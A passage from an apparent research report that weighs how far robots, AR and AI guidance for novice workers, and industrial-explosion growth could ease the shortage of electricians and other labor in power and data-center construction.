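| Welding pipelines and shop pipe | Routine | Fit the pipe, watch the weld, repair faults |
| Pulling and terminating cable | Winches routine, robots at the demonstration stage | Nearly everything except the heavy pulling |
| General construction work by humanoids | Demonstrations | Nearly everything |

### Solar panels

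The largest published result comes from Maximo, a company that grew out of the US utility AES. In March 2026 it finished placing 100 megawatts of panels at the Bellefield complex in California, according to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Its robot lifts a panel weighing 75 to 100 pounds and sets it on the steel tube that will turn it toward the sun. A tractor towed an earlier version of the robot along the row, according to The Robot Report.

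Maximo says each robot places 400 to 500 panels a shift. Its best crews install 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. The company has data from 180,000 installation cycles, about the number of panels in 100 megawatts. At 450 panels a shift, one robot would need 400 shifts to install that many, and the fleet of four that Maximo eventually had on site would need 100. Installing a gigawatt in 100 shifts would take 40 robots. Although the project is large for robots, it is a small fraction of the 43.3 gigawatts of large solar farms that US developers were expected to add in 2026.

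In a pilot at the Goorambat solar farm in Australia, the result depended heavily on which workers were counted. Luminous Robotics placed 5,000 panels there with a robot that picks up each panel and lays it on the rails, while one person fastens it and another tightens the bolts. Hava (2026), in *Rise of the robots*, quotes the company's Australian manager as saying that output per person rose by a factor of about 3.3. That figure is consistent with the robot's rate late in the trial, when it placed 75 panels an hour with a crew of two. The manager's figures for a whole shift are less impressive, at 450 panels with the robot compared with 600 to 700 for a manual crew of six.

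| Crew | Panels per shift | Panels per person | Compared with manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, no robot | 650 | 108 | 1.0 |
| Robot and two people | 450 | 225 | 2.1 |
| Robot, two people and a technician | 450 | 150 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus one person unpacking panels | 450 | 113 | 1.04 |

Luminous supplies a technician with each robot, usually someone trained in both mechanics and electronics, so the third row is a fairer count than the second. The fourth row may understate the labor savings, because the two installers might share the unpacking. But if the robot needs four people, it saves almost no labor. Luminous says the cost per watt is about the same as for manual work.

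The robot is improving quickly, though. It sometimes misjudged where a panel or rail was and had to try again, and the company's engineers sent 27 software updates in a month to fix such problems. It now takes six hours to place 450 panels. At its design speed of 130 panels an hour, it would place 780 in the same time, more than the manual crew places in a shift. Luminous plans to train ordinary site workers to operate the robot, but if each robot needed a technician, a fleet of 40 would need 40 technicians.

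Terabase, a California company, puts a small outdoor factory on the site. Robots there inspect assemblies of panels and steel tube and load them onto driverless rovers, which carry them to the rows. Workers then lift the assemblies off and mount them by hand, according to pv magazine (2026). One production line could handle 20 megawatts a week running nonstop, or about 7 running 60 hours a week. By April 2026, the first version had installed 40 megawatts, and two factories of the second version were available. One was due to work on part of a 457-megawatt solar farm in Texas in November, according to *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). Terabase expects a 2027 version to do the mounting too.

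Claims of faster installation can be hard to reconcile with the total number of panels installed. *Reducing risk, boosting scale*, a summary of Australian projects by the law firm Hamilton Locke, reports that a robot from the Chinese company Leapting installed nearly 10,000 panels in ten weeks and was 25 percent faster than manual crews. With a five-day week, that is only about 200 panels a day. The 25 percent probably refers to the hours when the robot was running, or to a much smaller crew.

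More Chinese manufacturers are entering the market. A nine-ton robot from Beijing Relu Robotics is working at a large solar plant in Algeria, according to *AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale PV construction* (2026). A subsidiary of the panel maker Trinasolar launched its own installation robot in September, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (2026).

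None of these machines does much to relieve the shortage of electricians, because the inverters and the substation still need the same electricians and testers. In Australia, backpackers do much of the panel installation, and builders' main difficulty is keeping them at remote sites for six months. Robots ease that problem and spare people from lifting heavy panels all day in the heat.

### Piles

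Built Robotics adapts excavators to drive the steel piles that hold up solar panels. According to pv magazine (2023), the company said one machine and two people could install 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team. But in a 2025 trial at Goorambat, a prototype installed 120 a day, while human crews averaged more than 250, according to Renew Economy's *Robots are coming! Machines being tested at solar projects for pile driving*. The prototype used two machines, one to position each pile and one to vibrate it into the ground. They took from February to mid-April to install 1,700 piles, which is only about 14 days of work at 120 a day, so they must have spent most of the trial idle or being adjusted.

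Robots can make up for low speed by working longer hours. In ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, Built Robotics' chief executive says that its robots, running 24 hours a day, have done 2.5 times as much in a week as traditional methods on some projects. Longer hours could explain nearly the whole gain, since a machine that runs around the clock for five days works 120 hours, 2.4 times as many as a crew on ten-hour days. Someone still has to bring piles and fuel at night, and the operators need special training. At the time of the Australian trial, the operators were either Built's own employees or people it had trained.

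Contractors evidently think the machines are worth having. Blattner, a large US builder of solar farms, agreed in September 2025 to use dozens of Built's robots over three years for piles, surveying, trenching and other work (RoboticsTomorrow, *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction*, 2025). The contractor MasTec made a similar deal with Gritt, a startup whose robotic attachments fit ordinary construction equipment (Thibault, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*, 2026). Neither deal shows how many hours the robots save.

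### Power lines

Drones can replace the helicopter that flies a light line from tower to tower at the start of stringing. Infravision sells drones for this, along with compatible ground equipment and stringing hardware, according to The Robot Report's *Infravision raises $91M for power line maintenance drones* (2025). In a March 2026 Business Wire release, the company said it had installed more than 2,000 miles of line and had orders for over 50,000 more. It strung more miles in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

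This use is commercial and growing fast. But a "mile of line" may mean a mile of a single wire, and even a simple transmission line has at least three wires, so the finished routes could total far fewer miles. The drone also does only the first step, so a project still needs lineworkers.

China leads in robots for live lines, at least on the lower-voltage lines that run through towns. In Tianshui, an operator on the ground used a robot to strip insulation from a live 10,000-volt line and attach grounding rings, where crews can later connect safety grounds, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026). China Daily reports that the robot installs a set of rings in 25 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and that 26 provincial and municipal power companies use the technology. How much labor the robot saves also depends on how many workers each method needs.

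Even a state-owned company with central purchasing introduces such machines one place at a time. CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) describes a first use in April at an altitude of about 3,000 meters, in the same province as Tianshui. The local company used it to test whether the robot would work safely in the cold and thin air.

State Grid plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion), an average of 800,000 yuan each, according to Li in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. The plan covers inspection, emergency response and logistics as well as live-line work, so most of the robots may never handle wires. They will mainly maintain the existing grid, which will help construction only if State Grid reassigns the lineworkers they free up to building new lines.

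In the United States, the contractor Quanta has long used a truck-mounted robotic arm that holds live conductors out of the way while lineworkers replace a pole or an insulator. The arm makes the job safer and can avoid an outage, but the job still requires a crew.

### Floors, ceilings and pipes

Before anyone can install racks and conduit in a data center, someone has to mark where they go. Several companies sell wheeled robots that print the plan at full size on the concrete floor. A surveying instrument tracks the robot and corrects its position. A worker sets up the instrument, sweeps the floor and deals with places where the building doesn't match the drawings.

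Hilti, a toolmaker, introduced a ceiling-drilling robot in 2020. A worker steers it under the right area by remote control, and it uses a digital model of the building to find the exact positions, drills the holes and collects the dust. DeWalt, another toolmaker, reported in December 2025 that robots it developed with August Robotics drilled more than 90,000 holes in data center floors during a pilot, working up to ten times as fast as people.

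Even that speed has a limited effect on total labor. If drilling takes 5 of every 100 hours of electrical work, a robot that does it ten times as fast saves 4.5 of those hours, minus the time someone spends looking after the robot. The robot could still shorten the schedule if other crews are waiting for the holes.

Pipeline builders have used automatic welding since around 1970. A crew clamps a circular track around the joint, and a small carriage carries the torch along it. On large pipelines, a machine inside the pipe can also line up the two ends and make the first weld pass. People prepare the pipe ends, move the machines, watch the weld and repair what inspectors reject. The method suits pipelines because the crew welds the same kind of joint hundreds of times in a row.

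In a pipe shop, a machine can turn the pipe while the torch stays in the easiest position. The Canadian company Novarc sells a robot arm that follows the joint as the pipe turns, under an operator's supervision, and says it produces three to five times as much as manual welding. The operator has to qualify separately under the welding code but doesn't need the hand skill required to pass the 6G test. The joints left to weld at the power plant are often at valves and elbows, close to walls or other pipes, where a welding machine may not have room to travel all the way around. So automation favors welding as much as possible in the shop and leaves the awkward joints to the best welders.

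### Why cable is hard to handle

A robot needs only six numbers to describe where a rigid box is, three for its position and three for its orientation. It needs many more to describe a cable, which can bend anywhere along its length. A cable also springs back when released, by an amount that depends on its stiffness, the temperature and how long it has been wound on a reel, so two lengths of the same cable can respond differently to the same push.

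Pulling cable through conduit adds friction, which multiplies the tension at every bend:

$$T_{\text{out}} = T_{\text{in}}\,e^{\mu\theta}$$

Here $T_{\text{in}}$ is the tension before the bends, $T_{\text{out}}$ the tension after them, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction and $\theta$ the total angle of the bends in radians. With $\mu = 0.35$, one right-angle bend multiplies the tension by 1.7 and four multiply it by 9. The US electrical code generally allows no more than four right-angle bends between pulling points. A winch can easily supply the force, but workers at the other end straighten the cable as it goes in and apply lubricant. They also stop the pull if something catches, because too much force can damage the insulation where nobody will see it.

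Cable routes also differ, and a drawing may show which tray a cable belongs in but not how to run it past the forty cables already there. At the end of the route, an electrician may have to reach behind a breaker and start a bolt without seeing it. The electrician can feel when the thread catches or a connector is slightly crooked. A camera on a robot's wrist often loses sight of the connection just as the gripper reaches it, and most grippers have little or no touch sensing.

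Car factories need millions of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a vehicle. Machines cut and strip the wires and attach the terminals, but people still do most of the routing, even though the work is done on a fixed board in a well-lit factory. This is partly because cheap labor has been available, so it doesn't prove that robots couldn't do the work, but wiring in a data center is harder to automate.

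### Connectors and cables in the laboratory

Robots can learn to make a particular connection very reliably. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2024 that a robot had learned tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and pressing a cable into clips, with a success rate of 100 percent. The robot practiced each task on the real objects for 1 to 2.5 hours. A person took over when it went wrong, and the robot learned from those corrections and from its own attempts. A robot trained only to imitate people did far worse on the USB connector.

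The demonstration used light cables at a fixed workbench. An electrician on a site might make a few connections of one kind and then move on to another, so an hour or two of practice for each kind would be too slow. A contractor would need a robot that could apply what it had learned to new kinds of connections.

It would also need to recover from mistakes. If each connection succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of making $n$ connections without a failure is $p^n$. A robot that gets 99 percent right has only a 37 percent chance of wiring a cabinet with 100 connections without a failure. But if it detects each failure and can try again, it needs only about 101 attempts on average to make all 100 connections. In a 2023 paper on routing a cable through a series of clips, Luo and colleagues gave the same reason for training their robot to retry steps instead of trying to make every step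 perfect.

A robot can easily tell when it has failed to plug in a USB connector. But if it nicks the insulation inside a high-voltage termination, it gets no signal that it did anything wrong, so neither retrying nor practice helps.

### Humanoids

A humanoid robot could in principle use existing ladders, tools and cabinets. In 2018, Japan's national research institute AIST showed one fixing a sheet of plasterboard to a wall in a laboratory mock-up of a building site. A *South China Morning Post* article by Yang on the State Grid plan includes a photograph of a China Southern Power Grid employee controlling a humanoid, also in a laboratory.

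The best example of a humanoid robot doing real electrical work has only a head and two arms, mounted on the boom of a truck. The railway company JR West began using it in 2024 to maintain equipment above its tracks. The robot still needs an operator in the cab, who sees through its cameras and moves its arms. It can lift about 40 kilograms and keeps people away from heights and live wires.

Remote control could help even if each job still needed as many workers. If an electrician in Ohio could control a robot in Texas in the morning and another in Virginia in the afternoon, that would ease local shortages like Abilene's and save travel time. But the robots would have to be nearly as fast as a person, and today's remote-controlled robots are usually slow and clumsy at fine work.

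Humanoid robots are no longer rare or especially expensive. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, and its G1 model lists at $13,500. But manufacturers mostly show them doing light household chores or athletics. Those demonstrations are little evidence that the robots could survive months of dust and rain or push a stiff cable onto a terminal.

### Is the software or the hardware holding robots back?

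Optimists point out that a robot's hardware can be more capable than the software controlling it. If a person can do a job by operating the robot remotely, its arms, motors and cameras must be good enough for that job, and only the control has to improve. Similarly, some people who have lost their hands farm, weld and work in construction with a simple split hook that gives them almost no sense of touch, because they are good at planning around its limits. A sufficiently intelligent AI might do the same with a crude gripper.

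Software can also improve much faster than machinery. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks thought to be beyond current robots, and within months the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Luminous could send its robot a new program almost every day without changing the arm. On this view, better AI would quickly make much existing hardware useful, and builders could redesign the rest of the work to suit robots. Luminous is already discussing push-in fasteners with panel manufacturers, because nuts and bolts are harder for robots to handle than for people.

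Skeptics reply that touch is important. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, notes that the human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and doubts that robots will become dexterous by learning mainly from video. Electrical work also requires more reliability than household chores, because leaving even one connection in fifty loose is dangerous. Sites also vary more than developers expect. Luminous found that software tested indoors could fail on a slope, and the current Terafab is designed for one model of panel and one brand of tracker.

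The evidence so far supports the optimists on coarse, repeated work. Solar robots went from handling a few hundred panels in tests to 100 megawatts on one project, and better vision and planning would probably solve most of their remaining problems. But the pile-driving results show that solving such problems can take years longer than a manufacturer says.

The skeptics are right about today's robots when it comes to cable, but their case is weaker for new buildings than for old ones. A designer can leave room for a gripper, replace bolted terminals with plugs and have factories terminate many cables before delivery. Robots could also learn to avoid hidden faults if a laboratory had them make thousands of terminations, tested each one at high voltage and cut open the failures to find the cause. They don't get that feedback on a building site. This training wouldn't help much in a fifty-year-old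 substation, where every cabinet is different and the drawings may be wrong.

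## Can AI guidance let beginners do skilled electrical work?

Until robots can handle cable, people will have to connect it. An AI could tell a beginner much of what an electrician knows during the job. Trials of guided assembly have mostly gone well, but there seems to be no published trial of beginners doing real electrical construction this way.

### How guided work would go

Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones, perhaps just their phones, so that an AI can watch and give each worker specific advice. On a power project, a beginner might wear smart glasses and an earpiece. The AI would identify the cable in front of the worker, explain the next step, check the result and call a human expert if it was unsure.

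Many guidance systems use augmented reality (AR), which overlays computer images on the wearer's view, such as the outline of a missing pipe. *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (2025) describes a research system that also follows the worker's speech and hand movements to adapt its advice. Most AR trials have tested simpler systems that show fixed instructions or a 3D model prepared in advance.

### Terminating one cable

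A typical 15,000-volt cable has a thin semiconducting layer, a metal shield and an outer jacket around its insulation. The worker has to cut these layers back before fitting the termination, which spreads out the electric field where the shield ends.

| Step | What an AI could supply | What takes practice |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the cable is dead | Which cable, where to disconnect it, what to test | Stopping when something looks wrong |
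| Cut back the layers | The right length for each layer | Cutting to the right depth |
| Clean the insulation | The solvent and the direction to wipe | Keeping dirt off on a windy site |
| Fit the termination | Its exact position | Holding it there as it shrinks |
| Attach the connector | The right crimping die and bolt torque | Little, with a good tool |
| Test the cable | The voltage, duration and meaning of the result | Setting up the test safely |

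Cutting the semiconducting layer is the hardest part to guide. The worker scores it partway through and peels it off, and a slightly deeper cut leaves a groove in the insulation. An AI can give the correct depth, but its camera can detect a groove only after the insulation has been cut. A stripping tool with a preset blade depth may help more than advice.

Wolf, Wolfer and colleagues (2021) measured these two kinds of mistake separately in *Comparing the effectiveness of augmented reality-based and conventional instructions*, a trial in which 21 medical students practiced inserting large tubes into a simulated patient's blood vessels. In the harder of two procedures, AR instructions reduced the score for knowledge errors from 53 to 18, but the score for handling errors stayed at 21.

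Testing a protection relay requires less dexterity and more diagnosis. An AI could compare the relay's settings with the engineer's file, calculate the current it should read and suggest which wire to check if the reading is wrong. The technician still has to connect the test equipment safely. Disconnecting a current transformer's output while current flows through the main conductor, for example, can produce a dangerous voltage. If connecting the equipment can be made safe, guidance might help the scarce relay testers more than it helps electricians.

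### Trials with conduit, bolts and wires

The trial closest to electrical construction is *Augmented Reality for Enabling Un- and Under-Trained Individuals* (Chalhoub, Ayer and Ariaratnam, 2021). It gave AR headsets to construction professionals, construction students and people with no construction background. Participants assembled precut electrical conduit and marked where outlets should go on a wall.

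| Group | Conduit assembled correctly | Average assembly time | Average vertical error in marking outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 89% | 285 seconds | 2.7 cm |
| Construction students | 61% | 300 seconds | 3.0 cm |
| No construction background | 71% | 276 seconds | 7.1 cm |

With only 18 to 21 people per group in the conduit task, the differences in correctness could be due to chance. The people without a construction background marked the outlets faster than the professionals but less accurately, perhaps because they didn't know why accuracy mattered. No beginners worked from paper plans, so the trial can't show how much AR helped them. An earlier trial by two of the same researchers compared AR with paper among people already in the industry, and found that AR reduced assembly time by 45 percent and mistakes by 75 percent.

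A much larger recent trial included that comparison for beginners. In *Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction*, Chaudhari (2025) analyzed how 219 students and 98 industry workers fitted plastic pipe and conduit into a full-size model. Compared with paper drawings, a detailed AR model reduced the time by 17 percent for students and 11 percent for workers. Students also left about 40 percent fewer errors uncorrected, while the workers showed no significant change. A less detailed AR model didn't significantly reduce either group's time. Participants pushed the pieces together by hand and didn't pull or connect any wire.

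Bolted connections may be a good first task for beginners, because a tool can measure the result. In *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025), augmented reality instructions combined with a wrench that reports its torque reduced the average time from 623 seconds with the conventional method to 339, and the number of people who made a mistake from 23 to zero.

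Wiring trials have mostly used factory tasks. In *Investigating the Impact of Augmented Reality Instruction Modes*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) review earlier results, including time savings of 31 percent on a 20-wire task and 27 percent on laying a large number of wires. In their experiment, novices routed eight wires on a flat board with the path shown on a monitor. They were 18 percent faster with a plain colored line than with an animated one, with no significant difference in errors. The path of a power cable that has to bend around forty others in a tray is much harder to show this way.

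The benefit can also wear off quickly. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), staff assembled instruments faster with AR than with a paper manual, but mainly if they had used that instrument set fewer than four times before. An electrician who makes the same connection all week might therefore stop needing the headset after a day or two. Guidance should help people more if their tasks keep changing, such as testers who work on many brands of relay.

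### Can guidance teach a practiced hand?

Welding trials are more encouraging about dexterity than the medical trial. *WeldAR* (2026) reports on 24 novices who wore an AR helmet while welding real steel. The display turned red when they moved the torch too fast or held it at the wrong angle. Novices who trained with the helmet first did better on their first unaided test than those who learned from videos, and they kept their skill when they later switched to video lessons. But the test measured how they moved the torch rather than the strength of the weld, and they welded short lines on small plates, which takes much less skill than passing the 6G pipe test.

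Like electrical testing, ultrasound scanning requires the operator to handle a probe while interpreting a display. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, a 2025 trial, 240 patients had one heart scan by an expert and another by a novice with AI guidance. Five cardiologists who didn't know who had done each scan found no significant difference in what they could assess. The software recorded automatically when it rated the view good enough, and 99.7 percent of those clips were usable. Only 40.5 percent of the clips that novices recorded manually were usable, probably in part because they did so when the software hadn't found a good view.

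Results outside such trials are less impressive. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* followed health workers in rural and remote communities who used AI guidance after a day of laboratory training. They got usable images in 72 percent of attempts at one heart view and 55 percent at another, and did better after their first ten scans. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit* tested guidance for a view of the abdomen. Novices took a median of 85 seconds with guidance and 53 seconds without it, and their images were no better.

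Ultrasound is also better suited to AI guidance than cable work is, because the software analyzes the image it is meant to improve and the operator can try again. A worker who cuts too deep into a cable has to cut it back and start over, which is possible only if enough cable is left.

The largest test of a general AI assistant for physical work had disappointing results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a random half of 153 novices had access to the best AI models of summer 2025 during eight weeks of laboratory work. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, though the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Participants typed questions and uploaded photos instead of having an AI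 watch them work, and today's models are far more capable. Still, both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do a task is hard to replace with text.

### Do the models know enough?

Tests on building rules suggest that AI models could give a beginner wrong advice. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code. The proprietary models answered about 80 to 90 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. On open questions, the kind a worker on site asks, human experts rated the models' accuracy at only about 50 to 70 percent, and most answers had major problems. There seems to be no comparable public test on the US electrical code.

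Research on circuits is also a weak guide to site work. In *AITEE* (2025), even large open models from 2024 had fundamental trouble describing circuits from written lists of their parts and connections, but those models are now badly out of date. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested models on 433 questions on subjects such as power systems, many with diagrams, and their accuracy fell into two distinct tiers. A technician in an old substation may have to discover that the drawing is wrong, which exam questions with correct diagrams don't test. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well models find faults in a real substation.

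### What utilities and contractors use

Companies mostly use guidance tools to train people, display instructions or connect workers to a human expert. The California utility PG&E is testing headsets in Oroville, but its *Augmented Reality Takes Root in Vegetation Management* (2026) describes simulations that assess tree inspectors before they go into the field. Siemens has worked with the software company Bilt on headset instructions for electrical products, aimed at apprentices and new electricians, according to Drives & Controls. EON Reality's *EON Assist IQ Brings AI-Powered Field Guidance to Industrial Operations* (February 2026) announced smart-glasses software that gives step-by-step instructions and checks photos of the work. None of these companies has published a measured gain in electrical construction.

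Remote expert help predates AI guidance. Fortune (2014) described a contractor, Lee Co., that was building a command center where experienced workers could watch video from younger workers' safety glasses and advise them. By 2019, a GE service manager in Singapore was getting calls almost every day from engineers who needed help with emergency repairs, some at substations (Olson, *Gear Heads*, 2019). Remote help clearly has some practical value, but twelve years of camera glasses haven't removed the need for experienced people on site.

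### When a wrong answer can kill

An AI that guides 50 beginners through 200 steps each per day and gets 99.9 percent of the steps right still gives ten wrong instructions a day. Most would only waste time or material, but a wrong answer about which cable is live could kill someone.

An experienced electrician might notice such a mistake, but a beginner has little reason to doubt a confidently worded instruction. In *Construction must preserve trades knowledge to know when AI is wrong*, Mazzariello (2026), an executive and union carpenter, wants apprenticeships to teach the new technology without losing trades knowledge. AR could make the problem worse. In another of Chaudhari's experiments, displaying designs in AR made construction workers less skeptical of those they believed an AI had produced.

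The display can also distract people from danger. During the pipe assembly, Chaudhari switched on a flashing light representing a gas leak, which workers had to turn off. Five of the 37 workers with paper plans never did, compared with 9 of the 35 using the detailed AR model. The numbers are small, but AR users who did respond also took longer to do so, especially with the detailed model, which was the display that saved the most time on the task. A utility worker quoted in Canary Media's *Utilities envision role for augmented reality to train and assist workers* also found that AR got in the way a little, in a job that is mostly looking. An earpiece would avoid this, but it can't point at the right terminal.

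The AI may also lack information about the site. A worker's hands can hide a connection, glare can wash out a label, and a camera can't show whether a cable is live. Site conditions also change. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) warns that construction and commissioning now overlap at data centers, so someone has to verify qualifications and tell crews about each change. If a circuit goes live at noon and nobody tells the AI, the instructions it gave that morning become dangerous.

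### Automatic checks and remote experts

AI could help with some of these problems by inspecting every joint. It could compare a photo of each connection with the drawing and record the torque reading from the wrench. This might save human inspectors much of the time they spend on routine connections. But if the same model looks up the wrong torque and then checks the bolt against it, the bolt will pass inspection. The check should therefore use separate data or a physical measurement, such as a resistance test. For cable terminations, the crew also needs to photograph the bare insulation before covering it and run a high-voltage test afterward.

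Human experts could remotely handle whatever the AI is unsure about. Suppose each beginner calls for help once an hour and a call lasts five minutes on average. If one expert serves ten beginners and calls come at random, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about seven minutes. If ten experts share the calls from a hundred beginners, the wait falls to about half a minute. A national center could therefore make much better use of scarce specialists than separate sites can.

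Visual markings overlaid on the worker's view may also work better than spoken instructions. *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* cites a trial in which trainees made an average of 0.18 errors per task when AR markings directed their attention, compared with 1.94 with spoken instructions alone. But a remote expert can't physically stop a worker from making a dangerous move, and the system fails if the AI is confidently wrong and doesn't call the expert.

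The most effective precaution is to keep guided beginners away from live equipment. They would still have plenty of cable to pull and connect before a new site is energized. A qualified person should disconnect and lock out every possible power source, test that the equipment is dead, and ground it where necessary. Even a disconnected cable can pick up a dangerous voltage from a live line beside it. Keeping beginners away from live equipment protects them but doesn't prevent hidden faults, and it leaves most of the final commissioning to specialists.

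### Who would be allowed to do it?

In most states, a beginner following AI instructions through an earpiece would still legally be an unlicensed worker who needs supervision, and the limits on apprentices per journeyman could apply. State rules would determine whether an expert on video counts as a supervisor. The contractor would generally remain responsible for its employees' safety and for faulty work, even if the AI gave the wrong instruction. A contractor might therefore want the AI company to share the liability before using the AI for dangerous work.

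Regulators could approve guidance for one task at a time. The Food and Drug Administration did something similar in 2020, when it authorized software that guides people through heart scans. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the main study, in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8 percent of the scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The study didn't show that the nurses could diagnose patients or do everything a trained sonographer does.

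A similar trial for cable terminations would be fairly simple to run. Beginners with AI guidance, beginners with a paper manual and journeymen could each make a few hundred terminations on cables that aren't connected to anything. A laboratory could then test and dissect the terminations, as it might when training robots. If the guided beginners did as well as the journeymen, a state could let them make that one type of termination under remote supervision.

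## How long would labor limit power construction during an AI takeoff?

In a takeoff, AI could improve robots, factory production and guidance for beginners at the same time. Labor would probably still limit power construction for a few years after AI can do intellectual work as well as people. How many years depends mostly on when robots can handle cable and who is allowed to test the finished installation.

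### Tenfold output without robots?

An industrial explosion is a hypothesized feedback loop in which machines build more machines at an accelerating rate. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their analysis a rough research note, expect it to start with AI directing human workers, reorganizing factories and coordinating large projects. In the second stage, AI-controlled robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the note's forum version, they estimate that the first stage would bring about a tenfold gain within a few years, based on three factors whose product of 12 they round to 10. The last column below gives a rough estimate of what each factor could be for ordinary electrical construction.

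| Source of the gain | Their factor | Their reason | Electrical construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.2–1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | 1.5–1.9 |
| More manual workers | 2 | People leave office jobs for manual work | 1.5–2 |
| Combined | About 10 | | 2.7–5.7 |

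The best electricians are faster partly because they know more and partly because their hands are practiced. AI could make up for other electricians' lack of knowledge, but mostly not for their lack of practice. In the largest trial with pipe and conduit, augmented reality saved 11 to 17 percent of the time. An AI that watches the work and answers questions should save more, but it seems unlikely to double the average electrician's speed.

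The factor of three for better-run firms includes some double counting, since top firms also tend to employ better workers. If field crews spend about 52 percent of their paid time on productive work, the midpoint of the industry estimate, better organization could multiply their output by at most 1.9, by eliminating all waiting and wasted trips. Vogtle's crews took 1.53 times the planned hours, in large part because their work packages weren't ready. AI could plausibly fix much of that. Tripling output would require changing the work itself, for example by moving it to factories.

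The third factor is the most plausible. Doubling the number of electricians would take roughly 819,000 more people, about half a percent of the US labor force, and in a takeoff many office workers would be looking for jobs. Even Massachusetts's strict limit of one apprentice per licensed electrician would allow roughly that many apprentices. But the number of relay testers can't double this way unless their customers stop requiring years of experience.

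A three- to sixfold increase would still be an enormous boom. It would take time, because contractors would have to trust the guidance before reorganizing their crews around it.

### The work left for robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, focuses on the second stage. Binder assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and asks how fast the physical economy could then grow with today's technology.

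One part of the series sorts the tasks in the jobs that a rapidly expanding industrial economy would need. More than half of the work either disappears or could be done remotely by an AI. Operating machines such as cranes accounts for 6 percent, and reading instruments and inspecting things for 8 percent. The remaining 33 percent requires movement and dexterity. About half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can remove most of the variation, and another third is outdoor field work. The rest, about 6 percent of all the labor, is installation, maintenance and repair. This work is the hardest to automate, especially when it involves stiff cable or connections made by feel.

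Much of an electrician's day falls within that six percent, so the average for the whole economy understates how hard power construction is to automate.

The series separates two delays. The first is the time it takes to build enough robots, power plants and factories once engineers know what to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates this delay from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. The model starts with full automation, keeps everyone's consumption at today's level or higher, and invests the rest of the output wherever it speeds growth most. Machinery and metal production double within months. Utilities are the slowest of the key sectors to double, because the country already produces a lot of electricity and power plants need a lot of capital. They take about four to five years once the model includes construction time and realistic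 savings, and just under seven in a pessimistic case. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first.

The second cause of delay is designing robots that can do the work. Binder expects this to add little time, because AI operators could report what goes wrong and help engineers improve the robots while the factories are still expanding. Meanwhile, people would do the few percent of tasks that robots couldn't.

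Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar growth rate with a simpler calculation. American factories produce output each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so in principle they could duplicate themselves in two years. Running them day and night under AI management might cut that to one year.

A country could double its generating capacity in about five years without robots. China added 550 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, increasing its total by about a sixth, and at that growth rate its capacity would double in under five years. But most of the new capacity was wind and solar, which yield less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, and the United States would have to find a substitute for China's much larger construction workforce.

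### The case for slower change

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. Three bear directly on power construction: regulators might restrict AI, some inputs such as land, energy and capital might be impossible to expand quickly, and physical tasks might take much longer to automate than intellectual ones. They find the objection about physical tasks among the more compelling, but judge each one unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

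Their conclusion is compatible with a long labor shortage. They ask whether explosive growth will happen at all, and they consider transitions of 30 or 40 years before judging anything slower implausible. A ten-year shortage of electricians would be disastrous for a data center developer but would hardly change their answer.

The economists Jones and Tonetti emphasize "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however good machines become at everything else. They calculate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. On this view, faster growth comes mainly from automating the next task, which for a power project may be terminating cable.

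Binder replies that a few unautomated tasks matter less than they seem to. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all do that one, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a more general version. If people must still do a share $f$ of the tasks and machines do the rest almost for free, then

$$\text{increase in output} = f^{(1-\rho)/\rho},$$

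where $\rho$ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. With $f = 0.1$ and $\rho = -1$, output rises a hundredfold. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the increase shrinks to $1/f$, or tenfold, which is the rule behind Binder's figure of 20.

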